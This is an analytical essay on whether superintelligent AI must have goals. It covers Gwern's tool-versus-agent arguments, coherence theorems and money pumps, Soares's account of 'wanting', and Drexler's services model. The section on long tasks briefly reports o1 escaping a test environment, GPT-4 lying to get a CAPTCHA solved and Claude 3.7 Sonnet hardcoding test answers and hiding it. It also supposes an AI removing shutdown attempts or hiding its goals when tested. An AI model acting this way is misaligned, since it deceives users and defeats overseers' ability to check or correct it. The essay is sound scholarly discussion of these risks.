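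### Gwern's economic argument: people are slow

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 and later revised it. In it, Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If part of a job cannot be made faster, it limits the gain from speeding up everything else:

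overall gain = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time taken by the part that stays slow, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose the town needs ten hours to settle on a flood plan, nine for the computer to work and one for the council to review the result. Then h is 0.1.

| Computer's speed-up | Total time | Overall gain | Further gain from dropping the review |
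|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | None | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times | 12 times |
| Unlimited | 1 hour | 10 times | Unlimited |

The town can't decide more than ten times as quickly while the council's review takes an hour, however fast the computer gets. If the review had taken half of the original time, the town could decide at most twice as quickly. Gwern gives the example of a trading program where human oversight causes half the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast.

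The last column matters most for Gwern's argument. At first, dropping the review saves the town very little time. Once the computer is 100 times faster, dropping it makes the whole process another 12 times faster. An owner might then accept an AI that is worse than people in several respects, simply because it doesn't have to wait for them.

People who work with a program can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players compete with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People still helped by preparing openings, but they added less and less during the game.

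This argument has limits, because speed is worth a sacrifice only where delay does significant harm. An hour's review makes no practical difference to a dam that takes six years to build. People can also review a sample of decisions, or approve a general rule in advance, which takes much less time than checking every action. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents or even stop it, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Karnofsky's proposal to remove approval steps one at a time, as each proves unnecessary, could gradually turn a tool into an agent.

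The argument from Amdahl's law also supports autonomy, but not necessarily goals. A fast trading program, like the gate controller, can follow fixed rules without supervision. The argument extends to goals only if there are jobs that a system does better by choosing actions for their effects.

Gwern gives an example of this incentive from YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then introduced a system trained by reinforcement learning, which took into account how a recommendation would affect what the viewer did later. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and that the new system could lead users towards "a different state", whereas the old one offered them familiar content. This is much better evidence for the incentive claim than the time saved by dropping a review,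 because the company replaced a predictor with a system that selected actions for their effects on people, and did so because the results were better.

### Gwern's intelligence argument: choosing what to learn

Karnofsky could accept all of this and still say that a tool would be as intelligent as an agent, only less convenient. Gwern disagrees. He argues that an AI can usually learn and reason better if it chooses what to compute, what to study and what to try, and that the methods that train a system to act can also train it to make these choices. Gwern finds such choices at several levels.

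| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single computation | What to concentrate on, what to store, when to stop | Attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others |
| Training | Which examples to study and how much to adjust after each | Spending more time on hard examples |
| Data collection | Which new examples to ask for | Active learning |
| Design | The network's size and layout | Automated search over network designs |
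| Environment | Which moves or experiments to try | AlphaGo playing against itself |

Active learning shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the town's engineers want to know, to the nearest millimetre, the water level at which a drain backs up. The level is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 millimetres. If they can only record what happens at the random levels the river reaches, they need about 2,000 observations before the gap between the highest safe level and the lowest overflowing one averages a millimetre.

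If the engineers can set the level in a test tank, they start at 500. If the drain backs up, they try 250 next, and if it doesn't, they try 750. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for random examples, but with log(1/ε) for well-chosen ones. To be ten times more precise, they would need ten times as many random observations, but only three or four more chosen tests.

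That is a toy problem with one unknown and no measurement errors, and real problems rarely give such a large advantage. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more for some experiments that adapt as results come in, over experiments that divide their measurements evenly.

The example also shows that the advantage may require little agency. The halving rule fits in a few lines of code and has no goal of keeping a street dry. A tool could print "test 250 next" and leave the engineer to fill the tank, as Karnofsky proposed for collecting data. It would need the same ten tests, and the only difference would be the wait for the engineer each time, so in this case the intelligence argument reduces to the argument about speed. The wait matters far more when a system has to make millions of attempts, though people can approve those in batches or let the system practise in a simulator.

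Gwern also says that the boundary between a program and its surroundings is less clear than it looks, using Karnofsky's own example of Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and the software then receives data about that traffic. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps the ones they use more. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent" whose hidden reward is usage and advertising revenue.

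But Karnofsky was talking about the software package with its map display, while Gwern's secret agent includes the company that runs the tests. The larger system can pursue revenue while the route planner inside it does not, as with the weather office and its printer. The example does show that an AI limited to giving advice can still affect the world, especially when millions of people follow the advice without checking it.

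### The proof that agents can't do worse

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to take no actions apart from communicating, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. Tools are therefore a special case of agents, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and it can do better when acting helps.

This is correct for the best possible systems. But developers can only use the systems their training finds with the data and money they have, and a larger set of possible systems is often harder to search. Suppose the town has measured rainfall and river levels in six storms. Curves with six adjustable numbers include every straight line, and one of them can pass through all six points exactly. But a straight line will often predict the river level in a seventh storm better, because the curve also fits the measurement errors.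 Similarly, an agent with limited training may do worse than a tool because it hasn't learned when not to act.

Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and operates long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Gwern also calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and says that training with more of these choices can take much more computing power. Gwern predicts that agents will win in the end, as computers and datasets grow, but the proof can't establish this because it depends on the resources that agents need.

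The argument also depends on a very broad idea of agency. Gwern counts attention as an action, along with the decision to spend longer on a hard input. If the forecast printer's model gives more weight to yesterday's pressure than to last week's, it exercises agency in this sense, although it has no preference about whether it rains. Under this definition, the necessity claim may well be true, because a superintelligence that treated every piece of information alike would be very inefficient. But the claim would then leave open whether a superintelligence has to pursue outcomes in the world. Only the choices in the last row of the table come close to pursuing such outcomes, and the example there is a program playing on a simulated board.

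A later note in the essay gives a better reason to doubt that the line between tools and agents is sharp. Gwern had considered agent-like planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. A predictor can evidently produce an agent's behaviour when that is a likely continuation of the text. This doesn't mean that it pursues an aim of its own from one text to the next, but the difference may not matter to a user who connects its output to the flood gates.

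Even if trained agents always beat trained tools, it wouldn't follow that superintelligence requires agency, because both could be far better than people. One would also have to show that tools reach a limit below superintelligence, and Gwern argues for such a limit. A tool that learns from a fixed set of data can only give its best guess from that data, and data from human experts have large gaps, since experts avoid the worst mistakes. Programs trained only on human games of Go can respond badly to moves so poor that they never appear in the records. The problem is worse for tasks that need a long series of precise steps. A collection of random movements by a robot arm might not include a single successful grip to learn from. An agent can try its best attempt so far, see what goes wrong and improve on it.

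Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Karnofsky had allowed for cases like this in 2011, when he told Tallinn that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error because we know the rules completely and can simulate the game. He doubted that the method would produce general intelligence, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. AlphaGo's success fits both views, since practice took it past the people it had learned from, but in a game with known rules. A program may also have been able to surpass them by learning from a larger or better record of human games.

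## 2017 to 2025: whether competence forces a system to have goals

The coherence argument is far more general than the question of whether AlphaGo had to play against itself to surpass people. Its conclusion is that any sufficiently competent system must behave as if it maximised a utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it. If that is right, and if behaving this way amounts to having goals, then a superintelligence must have goals however engineers build it.

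The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Omohundro. Yudkowsky wrote a popular introduction to it in 2017. The usual version has four steps:

1. A system that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy. This means that another available strategy was better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none.
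2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.
4. Such an AI will pursue goals, and therefore also the usual instrumental goals, such as resources and staying in operation.

Much technical work takes the third step for granted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers typically describe an AI that has learned the wrong goal as one whose utility function differs from the intended one.

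### From preferences to a utility function

The mathematics dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any gamble with known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of dry streets and a 30% chance of a flooded town. They stated four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
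- *Transitivity.* An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other odds.
- *Continuity.* Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y if the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble if that chance is low enough.

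Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. The agent then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome x. To find the utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best and worst. For the river town's flood manager, dry streets get a 1 and a flooded town gets a 0. If the manager is indifferent between a wet market square and the 70% gamble above, the wet square gets 0.7. We can then predict choices the manager has never faced. An even chance of dry streets or a wet square is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85, so the manager will prefer it to an 80% chance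 of dry streets and a 20% chance of a flood, which is worth 0.8.

### The money pump

Thornley points out that nothing in this theorem concerns exploitation or dominated strategies. The link to these ideas comes from a different kind of argument, the money pump.

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash. It pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A, which leaves it with A and 97 in cash. After 33 such rounds, it has A and 1 in cash. It could have kept A and all its money, so its strategy was dominated. No utility function fits this trader, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

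A trader who knew that exactly these three offers were coming could escape by stopping at C, which it prefers to the A it would otherwise end up with. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with more elaborate pumps, at least one for each of the four axioms, meant to exploit even agents who know every offer in advance.

### Shah's objection: everything maximises something

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that step 3 is empty unless we restrict what the utility function can be about. For any system at all, we can write a function that scores each action a in light of the whole history h that came before it:

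U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over ten steps, the system's actual behaviour earns 10 points, and any other behaviour earns fewer. A broken robot twitching on the floor therefore maximises a utility function, and so do the forecast printer and the gate controller. Even the trader's losses could be a success if it valued the sequence of swaps. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them.

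So we can't tell whether a system will gather resources, print forecasts or twitch just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Shah distinguished the argument that intelligence implies goals from the argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and his post disputes only the first.

One way to repair the argument is to ask how simple the utility function is. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but proposes that a system is goal-directed when describing its goals is a shorter way to predict its behaviour. The twitching robot's utility function is as long as a list of its twitches, while the four words "keep the town dry" predict a great deal about the flood manager. This is a sensible way to identify systems with goals, similar to Dennett's, but it doesn't show that every competent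 system has them.

Yudkowsky replied that training would remove such strange preferences. If a training procedure scores later outcomes, it will give low scores to systems that run in circles, and the systems that survive will act as if they ranked outcomes consistently. That seems right, but then the goal comes from what the developers chose to score, rather than from competence alone. Nobody scores the forecast printer, for example, on what happens to the town. In *Foom and Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes says the missing premise is that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes. He thinks Yudkowsky relies on this premise, although a commenter objected that Yudkowsky never says so.

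### Grace's reply: pressure instead of proof

Grace improves the coherence argument by weakening it. Shah showed that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but Grace argues that it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function for it, since coherence also depends on the system's internal preferences.

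Her example is a shopping assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant really has preferences for better memberships and for saving money, but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence. The assistant and its makers then have a reason to change it, and competing assistants that waste less will tend to replace it.

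Grace also expects these changes to make systems more goal-directed. A system that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it makes little progress, like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive towards different towns. Removing the conflict would most likely produce a more effective version of the same system, rather than one whose goal is to twitch.

This is probably the best version of the coherence argument, and it no longer supports the necessity claim. Grace writes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that the argument does not obviously apply to a system without anything like preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary from AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, also concludes that coherence does not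 logically require goal-directedness.

### Thornley's objection: agents that can't compare

Thornley went through the theorems cited for step 1 and found none that proves it. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not involve exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments do, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

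Completeness is the weak point. An agent that is indifferent between two ten-dollar bills will take whichever comes with an extra cent. But suppose the flood manager has enough pumps to save either the school or the museum, and has no preference between them. If it still has no preference when saving the school would also save the bicycle shed, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap* rather than indifference, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

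Such a gap looks exploitable. Suppose the manager's pumps are at the school. An official asks it to move them to the museum, and it agrees because it doesn't prefer the school. By the time the official asks it to move them back, the playground has flooded. It agrees again because it doesn't prefer the museum to a school with a flooded playground. The result is worse than if it had never moved the pumps.

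However, the manager could have refused either request without acting against any preference, whereas the circular trader preferred what it was getting in every swap. Thornley therefore suggests a rule that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the manager would leave the pumps at the museum because it had already given up an undamaged school. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work on this agent either.

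Commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that its title depends on a narrow definition. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of coherence. The objection to the title is fair, but the looser results don't restore step 1. Another reply is that the rule itself gradually fills the gaps in the manager's preferences. Once the manager has given up the undamaged school for the museum, it acts as if it preferred the museum to the damaged school. This may be true of options it has already faced, but it gives no reason to expect complete preferences about everything else.

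Shah finds a utility function for every system, while Thornley describes systems that have none. These claims are compatible because Shah's functions score entire histories of behaviour, whereas Thornley is concerned with preferences among particular things, such as a dry school. To establish the necessity claim, the coherence argument would need a notion of utility that excludes the twitching robot but covers every competent system, and neither the theorems nor the money pumps provide one.

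Some philosophers who take instrumental goals seriously reject the argument that competence forces a system to have goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. He assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he doubts that optimisation must produce such agents. He also calls it "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable AI has to be an agent, though he expects people to choose to build agents anyway.

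### Ngo's six traits

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, and proposed that researchers look at the thinking inside a system rather than its behaviour. He described goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits, each a matter of degree.

| Trait | What it involves | A capable system that might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model |
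| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that only plans how to split up a question |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Weighing effects that are distant or far in the future | A system concerned only with its immediate task |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards one plan | A system whose parts pursue conflicting aims |
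| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | A system that carries out plans made by others but can't revise them |

Ngo argued that a system develops these traits only if its training selects for them. The human visual system does very sophisticated work without much of a goal of its own, but people easily assume that understanding the world and wanting to change it go together, because evolution selected our ancestors for acting successfully. Ngo also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. If it applies here, an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one with goals and desires. He could imagine language models learning to answer questions that no human can, without developing any of the six traits.

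Ngo also took the opposite possibility seriously. People became intelligent by pursuing goals in a complicated environment, and developers might have to train AI in a similar way. Systems that think far ahead would do better in such training. He also expected economic pressure to favour the most agent-like systems.

The list is useful because it splits the necessity claim into six smaller claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. Planning is the hardest trait to do without, since a machine can hardly design a dam without considering the order in which to build it. It is much less clear why designing a dam would require the machine to care about the distant future or be aware of its own place in it. Moravec's paradox is only suggestive here, because most of its familiar examples involve walking and seeing rather than having goals.

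### AlphaZero and productive desires

Even if intelligence doesn't require goals, a narrow system might develop them unprompted as it improves. Bostrom had warned that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" from powerful search. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that this cannot happen.

They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which beliefs are like a map and desires like a destination. A better map makes a destination easier to reach but does not determine which destination to choose. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, once the rabbit notices a lettuce, hunger produces a desire to eat it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person, has only the desire to get the pieces on a digital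 board into a winning position. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play.

According to Jebari and Lundborg, a system left to itself can only derive new desires from those it already has, and a derived desire is never more productive than its source. AlphaZero can derive a desire to advance a certain pawn from its desire to win, but not a desire to make paper clips, so it will never want anything outside chess, however good it gets at the game. They allow that someone could build a system with a broad desire and too little intelligence to act on it. Their example is a machine that turns ore into iron and eventually learns how much ore lies under people's houses. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake.

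Ngo published a reply objecting to their measure of intelligence, which is how well an agent satisfies its own desires. By that standard, a rock would be superintelligent if it desired to behave like a rock. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, requires an agent to do well in a wide range of environments. Ngo is right about what "intelligence" means, so AlphaZero is a poor example of a superintelligence without general agency. But the argument about where desires come from doesn't depend on how we define intelligence.

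Ngo's other, stronger objection is that a system can also get a new desire when something modifies it. Before training, a network that will learn the computer game StarCraft consists of random numbers and has no desire to win. The training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network has that desire, without involving any earlier desire. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training procedure is an outside influence, which they allow. But training is how developers make these systems more capable, so even if desires can't arise "by themselves", systems could still acquire them as they become more capable.

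It is still true that a fixed system does not acquire new aims just by learning more facts. The forecast printer will not begin to care about the river because its forecasts improve. This counts against the idea that goals arrive automatically with knowledge, but it offers little reassurance about general-purpose models, because a user can give them an objective in a single sentence, as with the scaffolded language models that Tarsney describes.

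### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argued for the necessity claim again in 2023, this time without utility functions. He used a purely behavioural definition of wanting, in which an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He argued that wanting in this sense is more or less the same thing as being able to complete long, unfamiliar tasks.

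Long projects go wrong in ways nobody planned for. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 2% chance of an unforeseen obstacle. A system that gives up at the first obstacle finishes with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it can get around nine obstacles out of ten, it finishes about 82% of the time. A system that never recovers can do equally well on a ten-step project, so short tasks are a poor test of persistence. After getting around an obstacle, the system also has to return to the same target.

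Soares's second claim, for which he said he was offering even less argument, was that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good food and the admiration of friends, and later invented contraception. An AI could similarly pursue something that was only correlated with success in training. If it is very good at removing obstacles, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another one to remove.

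Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. They describe how OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and how GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this from them.

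The o1 and GPT-4 cases show systems getting around obstacles to finish a task someone gave them. The Claude case is better evidence for Soares's second claim, because neither the users nor Anthropic wanted the model to cheat. Its behaviour is consistent with aiming to pass the test, which had coincided with solving the problem during training. But none of the three cases shows that a model kept pursuing anything after the task was over.

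### Where the persistence comes from

In 2023, one critic replied to Soares that most real-world agency would come from the scaffold, the program that calls the model. This program can tell a language model to make a plan, criticise it, carry out the next step, review the result and start again. The persistence comes from this loop, while the model only answers one request after another. The critic predicted that AI would write long novels with carefully prepared plots while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another commenter pointed out that nobody had agreed on how to measure "tool-like", which was most of what they disagreed about.

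This objection doesn't refute what Soares said about behaviour. If the loop and the model together keep the town dry through one emergency after another, then the pair wants it dry in his sense. But an engineer could delete that want by changing a line of code. The want might also last only as long as the task. A system that wants to finish a report by Friday has some reason to avoid being switched off before then, but none afterwards.

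A system can also be capable without doing long tasks alone. *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* includes the suggestion that ability can come from imitation as well as from choosing actions for their consequences. A council could carry out a very long project by consulting a superhuman oracle after every setback, with people supplying all the persistence. Soares's argument therefore supports the necessity claim only if a superintelligence has to complete such projects by itself.

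In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's case. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics consider dangerous, so they have a stake in the dispute. But their complaint has force if "wanting" means only succeeding at long tasks. Both sides expect a successful system to recover from setbacks, so seeing it recover would not show which side is right.

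Engineers could test whether a flood manager's persistence comes from a goal the model has acquired by editing the scaffold to switch its target from the north bank to the south after weeks of unforeseen problems. If the persistence comes from the scaffold or the task, the system should immediately apply all its skill to the south bank, and it should stop acting for either bank when the task ends, even if it still controls the gates. If the model has acquired a goal of its own, some effort should continue to go to the north bank, or to something else that turns up in unrelated tasks, such as passing tests or staying in operation.

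One such result would be weak evidence, because developers may have trained that model to drop a task on request, and a model that recognised the test might hide what it was pursuing. The trend across models would be more informative. If Soares is right, this leftover effort should grow as models manage longer and less familiar projects. If it stays near zero as they progress from hour-long to year-long tasks, even when they have no sign of being tested, then models can manage such projects without a lasting goal.

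## 2019 to 2026: how tools improve over time, and what gives the improvement direction

A machine without goals will not set out to improve itself, so something else has to keep improving it if it is to become superintelligent. Even if competence alone doesn't give a machine goals, superintelligence could still require goal-directed agency if that outside improvement stops too early.

The river town could improve its forecast printer simply by retraining it. Each spring, the engineers would leave the design alone and train the model on a longer record of storms. Suppose its average error in millimetres of rain follows this formula, where n is the number of winters in the record:

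error = 4 + 6 ÷ √n

With one winter of data the error is 10, with four it is 7, and with a hundred it is 4.6. More data shrinks the second term but not the 4, which comes from something the design cannot represent, such as the hills behind the town. To get below 4, someone has to change the design. A meteorologist might add the hills and reduce the 4 to 2, or have an AI program suggest ten thousand changes and keep the ones that reduce the error on storms the model has not seen.

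The printer has no goal in any of these cases. Only the last method can speed itself up, because a better AI may suggest better changes, including changes to AI. Many writers have assumed that this process, called recursive improvement, requires an agent with the goal of improving itself.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligence does not require goal-directed agency. He started from the fact that people make AI through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, searching for good network layouts, building tests and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a machine that can do everything. Drexler argued that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

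By 2017, programs were already searching for better network layouts and training rules, although people had to define what to search through. As programs take over more of the work, each advance speeds up the next. In Drexler's account, the whole field improves, as it does today, and there is no "self" that improves. The argument starts by assuming that programs can do this research without being agents, and someone who thinks certain research tasks need an agent would reject this.

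This research produces services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program, usually with limited resources and in limited time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and then it would stop. In this view, superintelligence is a growing collection of such services that eventually covers every task. One of the services is developing new ones, so when a client needs something that no existing system can do, the collection can produce a system that does it.

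Drexler also separates learning from competence, much as Chollet separated a training algorithm from the program it produces. We use "intelligent" for both a child's quick learning and an expert's skill. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert, and a released AI model often likewise keeps its skills without learning new ones. With self-driving cars, for example, the developer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it out, so no car needs a goal of improving its own driving. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet gathers more than eleven years of driving every day.

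In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler points out that the burden of proof is uneven. Anyone who thinks dangerous agency comes with high capability must show that it does in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas he needs only one workable design. Likewise, one working superintelligence without goal-directed agency would refute the claim that superintelligence requires it. But a design on paper doesn't yet do that, and his critics doubt that his would work well enough.

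### Would one integrated agent do better?

Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo had several reasons to expect that combining services would be hard. Many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he relied on an overall impression of them that came from essays, conversations and general knowledge, and that kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and hand it to another that does the writing. People are also poor at deciding where to divide a task, and single networks trained on a whole task had already beaten systems built from parts that people had specified. And if many services need the same abilities, it takes less work to build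 those abilities once.

The last point has turned out to be right. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task. Automating a thousand tasks would then cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same tasks cost just under $2 trillion. Companies did build general models first, though Drexler could hardly have known they would, since his report came out about two months before GPT-2.

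Drexler replies to arguments for integration that putting everything in one system gives only "the illusion of simplicity". Some mechanism must connect knowledge of chemistry to planning inside a single agent, and engineers could use the same mechanism to connect separate services. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show that the separate version would cost as little or work as well, and the history of foundation models suggests that it often doesn't.

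However, a general model isn't necessarily an agent. The same model can translate a letter and later check a proof without carrying a goal from one task to the other. Foundation models are evidence against Drexler's picture of many separately built systems, but not against his claim that a system can know a great deal while working only on the task it is given. Most of Ngo's arguments in this group support only the claim that knowledge will be integrated in one system, not that the system will have persistent goals.

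### Would the services add up to an agent?

Ngo's other worry was that a working set of services would behave like an agent anyway. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then connect the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this economic pressure towards agents was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

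A more technical version concerns coordination. Suppose the river town buys one service that forecasts rain, another that plans gate movements and a third that schedules the repair crew. Something still has to notice when a gate jams and call the crew. Ngo thought that an overseer able to combine services for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods. If the town trains such an overseer by scoring it on how dry the streets stay over the whole year, the overseer and its services together amount to the flood manager.

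Drexler answers that a group of agents need not act as one agent, even if each member is perfectly rational. One service can propose a plan while another is scored on finding faults in it, and the client can consult either. Services also can't easily collude if each is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, because such a function can't negotiate or adapt to a partner. He also notes, much as Shah did, that consistency is a weak requirement, since a system that acts only once can't reveal inconsistent preferences, however much knowledge it uses.

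*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of his views, compares the arrangement to a large human project. Planning teams produce alternatives, leaders choose among them, other teams carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems. Spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody involved understands everything. The comparison is apt, but a Moon programme has a goal that persists for years. Drexler describes a way to leave the goal with people and divide the work so that no machine needs to have that goal. The town could do the same if a human official decided when to call the crew.

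These replies show that services need not combine into an agent. If the services are good enough, that answers the claim that superintelligence requires goal-directed agency. The replies give much less reason to think people will keep the services separate. Drexler himself writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident. He thinks the practical case for building general self-modifying agents is weak, but he still expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it.

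### Stockfish: a test

Chess shows how far improvement can go when the only guide is a test. Stockfish is a free chess program from 2008. Since 2013, its developers have run most proposed changes through a public testing system called Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play the changed program against the current one thousands of times. The developers keep a change if the changed program wins, and they also accept simplifications that don't make the program weaker.

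The test has to detect gains too small for a grandmaster to see by watching. A typical match compares two hypotheses, that the change adds nothing and that it adds about two points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. A two-point advantage raises the expected score from 50% to 50.3%. The match stops when the results are about 19 times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, which can take tens of thousands of games.

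Small gains added up to about 120 Elo points for Stockfish in the first year of Fishtest, enough for an expected score of 67% against the version from the start of that year. In September 2020, version 12 added a small neural network that evaluates positions, an idea from programmers of shogi (Japanese chess). Version 12 won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11, with each pair consisting of the same opening played twice with colours swapped. Version 16.1, in February 2024, dropped the handwritten evaluation rules. Version 17, released that September, was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 16.

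People came up with most of the ideas for improving Stockfish, but match results determined which ones were kept. Stockfish searches for winning moves, so it has a goal within each game in the same narrow sense as AlphaZero. But it doesn't try to become better at chess, and a version that did would gain no advantage in a test match.

### AlphaFold: a loss function and its developers

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100.

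| Version | What DeepMind changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1 (2018) | A network predicts distances between parts of the protein, and a second step finds a shape that fits them | Median score of 58.9 on the hardest class of proteins |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | A single network produces the shape itself | Median of 87.0 on the hardest class and 92.4 overall |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | The model also places DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules | At least 50% more accurate than earlier methods on proteins' interactions with other types of molecule |

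The contest uses new proteins each time, so the scores of the first two versions are only roughly comparable, but the gain is far too large for the change in proteins to explain.

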